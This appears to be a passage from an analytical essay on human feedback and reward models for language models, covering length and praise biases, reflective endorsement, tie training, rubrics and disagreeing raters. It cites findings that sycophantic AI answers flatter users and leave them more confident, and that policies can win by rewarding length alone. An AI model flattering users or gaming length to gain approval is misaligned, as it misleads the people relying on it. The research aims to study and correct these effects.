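An effect is easier to call a bias when the question has a right answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations and more confident wording both made people surer that a model's answer was right, but the extra length didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that adding an explanation made people more likely to submit the model's answer as their own, whether or not it was right. People also rated responses with explanations more highly. Someone who wants the right answer would be unlikely to endorse being persuaded by an explanation of a wrong one.

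### Asking people what they endorse

The simplest reply is to ask people which influences on their judgement they accept. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a version called reflective endorsement, which means checking whether people still support what happened when they look back on it. This would catch an answer that someone likes today but regrets next month.

Asking people to look back on a conversation is less reliable if the AI changed their views during it. In Cheng and colleagues' second study, people came away from the sycophantic conversation more convinced that they had been right. If a developer then asked whether the AI had been correct to take their side, many would probably say yes, partly because it had taken their side. It would be safer to ask people before the conversation, or to ask a separate group who had not had it.

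The wording of the question matters as well. In the ratings analysed in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people's relative priorities among qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict how much they rewarded length, but their written requests did. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight. It is therefore better to ask "Should an answer score higher for being longer?" than "How much do you value conciseness?"

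Even a concrete question may fail if people don't notice what influenced them. The same analysis found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. A rater could sincerely say that only facts should count and still favour length, because length makes an answer seem more factual. Asking people to defend their choices is also risky, since in *Aligning to Illusions* some participants justified answers they had rejected. Showing people the result of a one-feature query, such as the 65% for praise, avoids relying on their memory or insight.

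People's answers about which reasons they endorse can be as unstable as their original ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking ratings by repeating questions after some time, rewording them and changing their order. The same checks would work for answers about endorsement, although they can't detect when two people consistently understand the same word in different ways.

### Slower and better-informed judges

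Another reply is to improve the judgements themselves. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected during a conversation favours whatever wins immediate approval, and that people should also reflect after acting on an answer. Someone who followed a chatbot's advice about a quarrel knows more about how good it was a month later than at the end of the chat. Similarly, a judge who opens the citations can stop rewarding irrelevant ones.

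Expertise alone doesn't remove the problem, since length, or something that came with it, also swayed the practising lawyers in JudgmentBench.

Training on ties can give a reward model some of the benefit of a careful judge. Suppose how good an answer looks correlates with its true quality at 0.8 after a quick glance and at 0.95 after careful study. The developer can't observe true quality, but can collect pairs of answers that look equally good after careful study and differ at a glance. Training on these pairs as ties reduces the reward model's reliance on the quick impression. It can't reduce reliance on features that still fool the careful judge, because that judge's assessment determined which pairs counted as equal.

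The mortgage example shows where this process stops. Let quality have a weight of 1, so that hasty raters treat praise as worth 0.62 points of quality, and suppose careful judges still treat it as worth 0.2. A careful judge will then call two answers equal when the plain one is really 0.2 points better. The reward model's score difference on that pair is

Δ = 0.2 × (weight on quality) − (weight on praise).

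The tie loss is lowest when Δ is zero, which happens when praise has a fifth of the weight of quality. With enough such ties, the weight on praise falls from 0.62 towards 0.2, but more ties from the same judges would not push it below 0.2.

Tie training spares judges from having to pick a winner between two nearly equal answers, when they might well be swayed by praise in one of them. The winner is chosen at random instead, which adds no preference for either version. The judges still have to recognise that the answers are equal. The method helps when a reward model has learned the wrong lesson from good judgements, but it can't supply better judgements than people have made.

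### Fixing the criteria beforehand

Developers can also decide in advance which attributes may count. Yang and colleagues tested this approach with rubrics, lists of criteria that legal experts had written for each task. Lawyers scored some documents against the rubrics and compared others in pairs. The pairwise comparisons recovered the intended order of quality much better (an average rank correlation of 0.91, versus 0.15 for the rubrics) and took less than half the time.

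This is weaker evidence against fixed criteria than it appears, because the better document was nearly always the longer one, so simply preferring length would also have recovered the intended order. The original comparisons can't show whether the rubrics missed real quality that the lawyers recognised or gave less credit for length. Yang and colleagues also note that rubric writers can overlook qualities that experienced readers recognise but find hard to list, and that a rater's overall impression can influence the score on every item.

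Someone also has to decide which features go on the list. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate feature, since longer answers can be more informative. In one experiment, they replaced the learned reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. In comparisons judged by language models, the resulting policy's answers to open questions beat the starting policy's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. A developer who considers length irrelevant would conclude that both the training and the evaluation had gone wrong, while one who considers it a sign of substance might see less of a problem.

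The developer usually decides what counts as spurious, by writing the raters' instructions, choosing the judges or approving the list. Crome's developers left much of the decision to Gemini. Cheng and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to count sycophancy as spurious, because people trust sycophantic models more and are more willing to use them again. For matters of fact, the best authority is probably a judge who has checked the facts. For matters of taste, such as praise or warmth, it makes more sense to let the people who will receive the answers decide, as long as someone first shows them how these features affect their choices.

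### When people disagree

Those people may not agree with one another. The 65% in the mortgage example could mean that every rater has the same mild preference for praise. It could also mean that three-quarters of the raters choose praise 80% of the time and the other quarter choose it 20% of the time, since 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%. In the second case, the true effects are +1.39 points for the larger group and −1.39 for the smaller one. A reward model with a single weight of 0.62 describes neither group, and a policy trained on it would flatter the smaller group even though they dislike it.

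The developer can tell these cases apart by giving each rater two such pairs with different questions. If everyone has the same mild preference, a rater's two choices will agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). If there are two groups, the choices will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). One choice per rater can't distinguish the cases, however many raters take part.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this variation heterogeneous treatment effects. It remains even if the developer assigns every prompt at random, unlike the confounding that arises when users write their own prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite a result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that averaging over these hidden differences amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks options by how often they beat the others.

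This rule can go against a majority. Suppose 55% of users prefer a plain answer to a warm one and a warm one to a gushing one. The other 45% like the warm answer best, then the gushing one, then the plain one. If users compare every pair equally often, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against plain | Wins against warm | Wins against gushing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
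| Warm | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Gushing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

A Bradley–Terry reward model trained on these comparisons gives the warm answer the highest score, although 55% of users prefer the plain one. If the developer had left out the gushing answer, which nobody likes best, the plain answer would have scored highest. The warm answer may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer would have chosen it, perhaps unknowingly, by deciding which answers to compare.

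The choice of raters can matter as much. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing them may have reduced noise, but it may also have excluded people who found the questions difficult, so developers should check whom they are removing.

Real preferences about length also vary this way. In the data behind *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people rate longer answers lower when other features are equal. The ratings couldn't be used to reliably identify these people. With a median of only six conversations per person, weights estimated from two halves of each person's conversations had a correlation of 0.02. One-feature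 queries would help, but even 50 answers from one person would leave a standard error of seven percentage points on that person's win rate.
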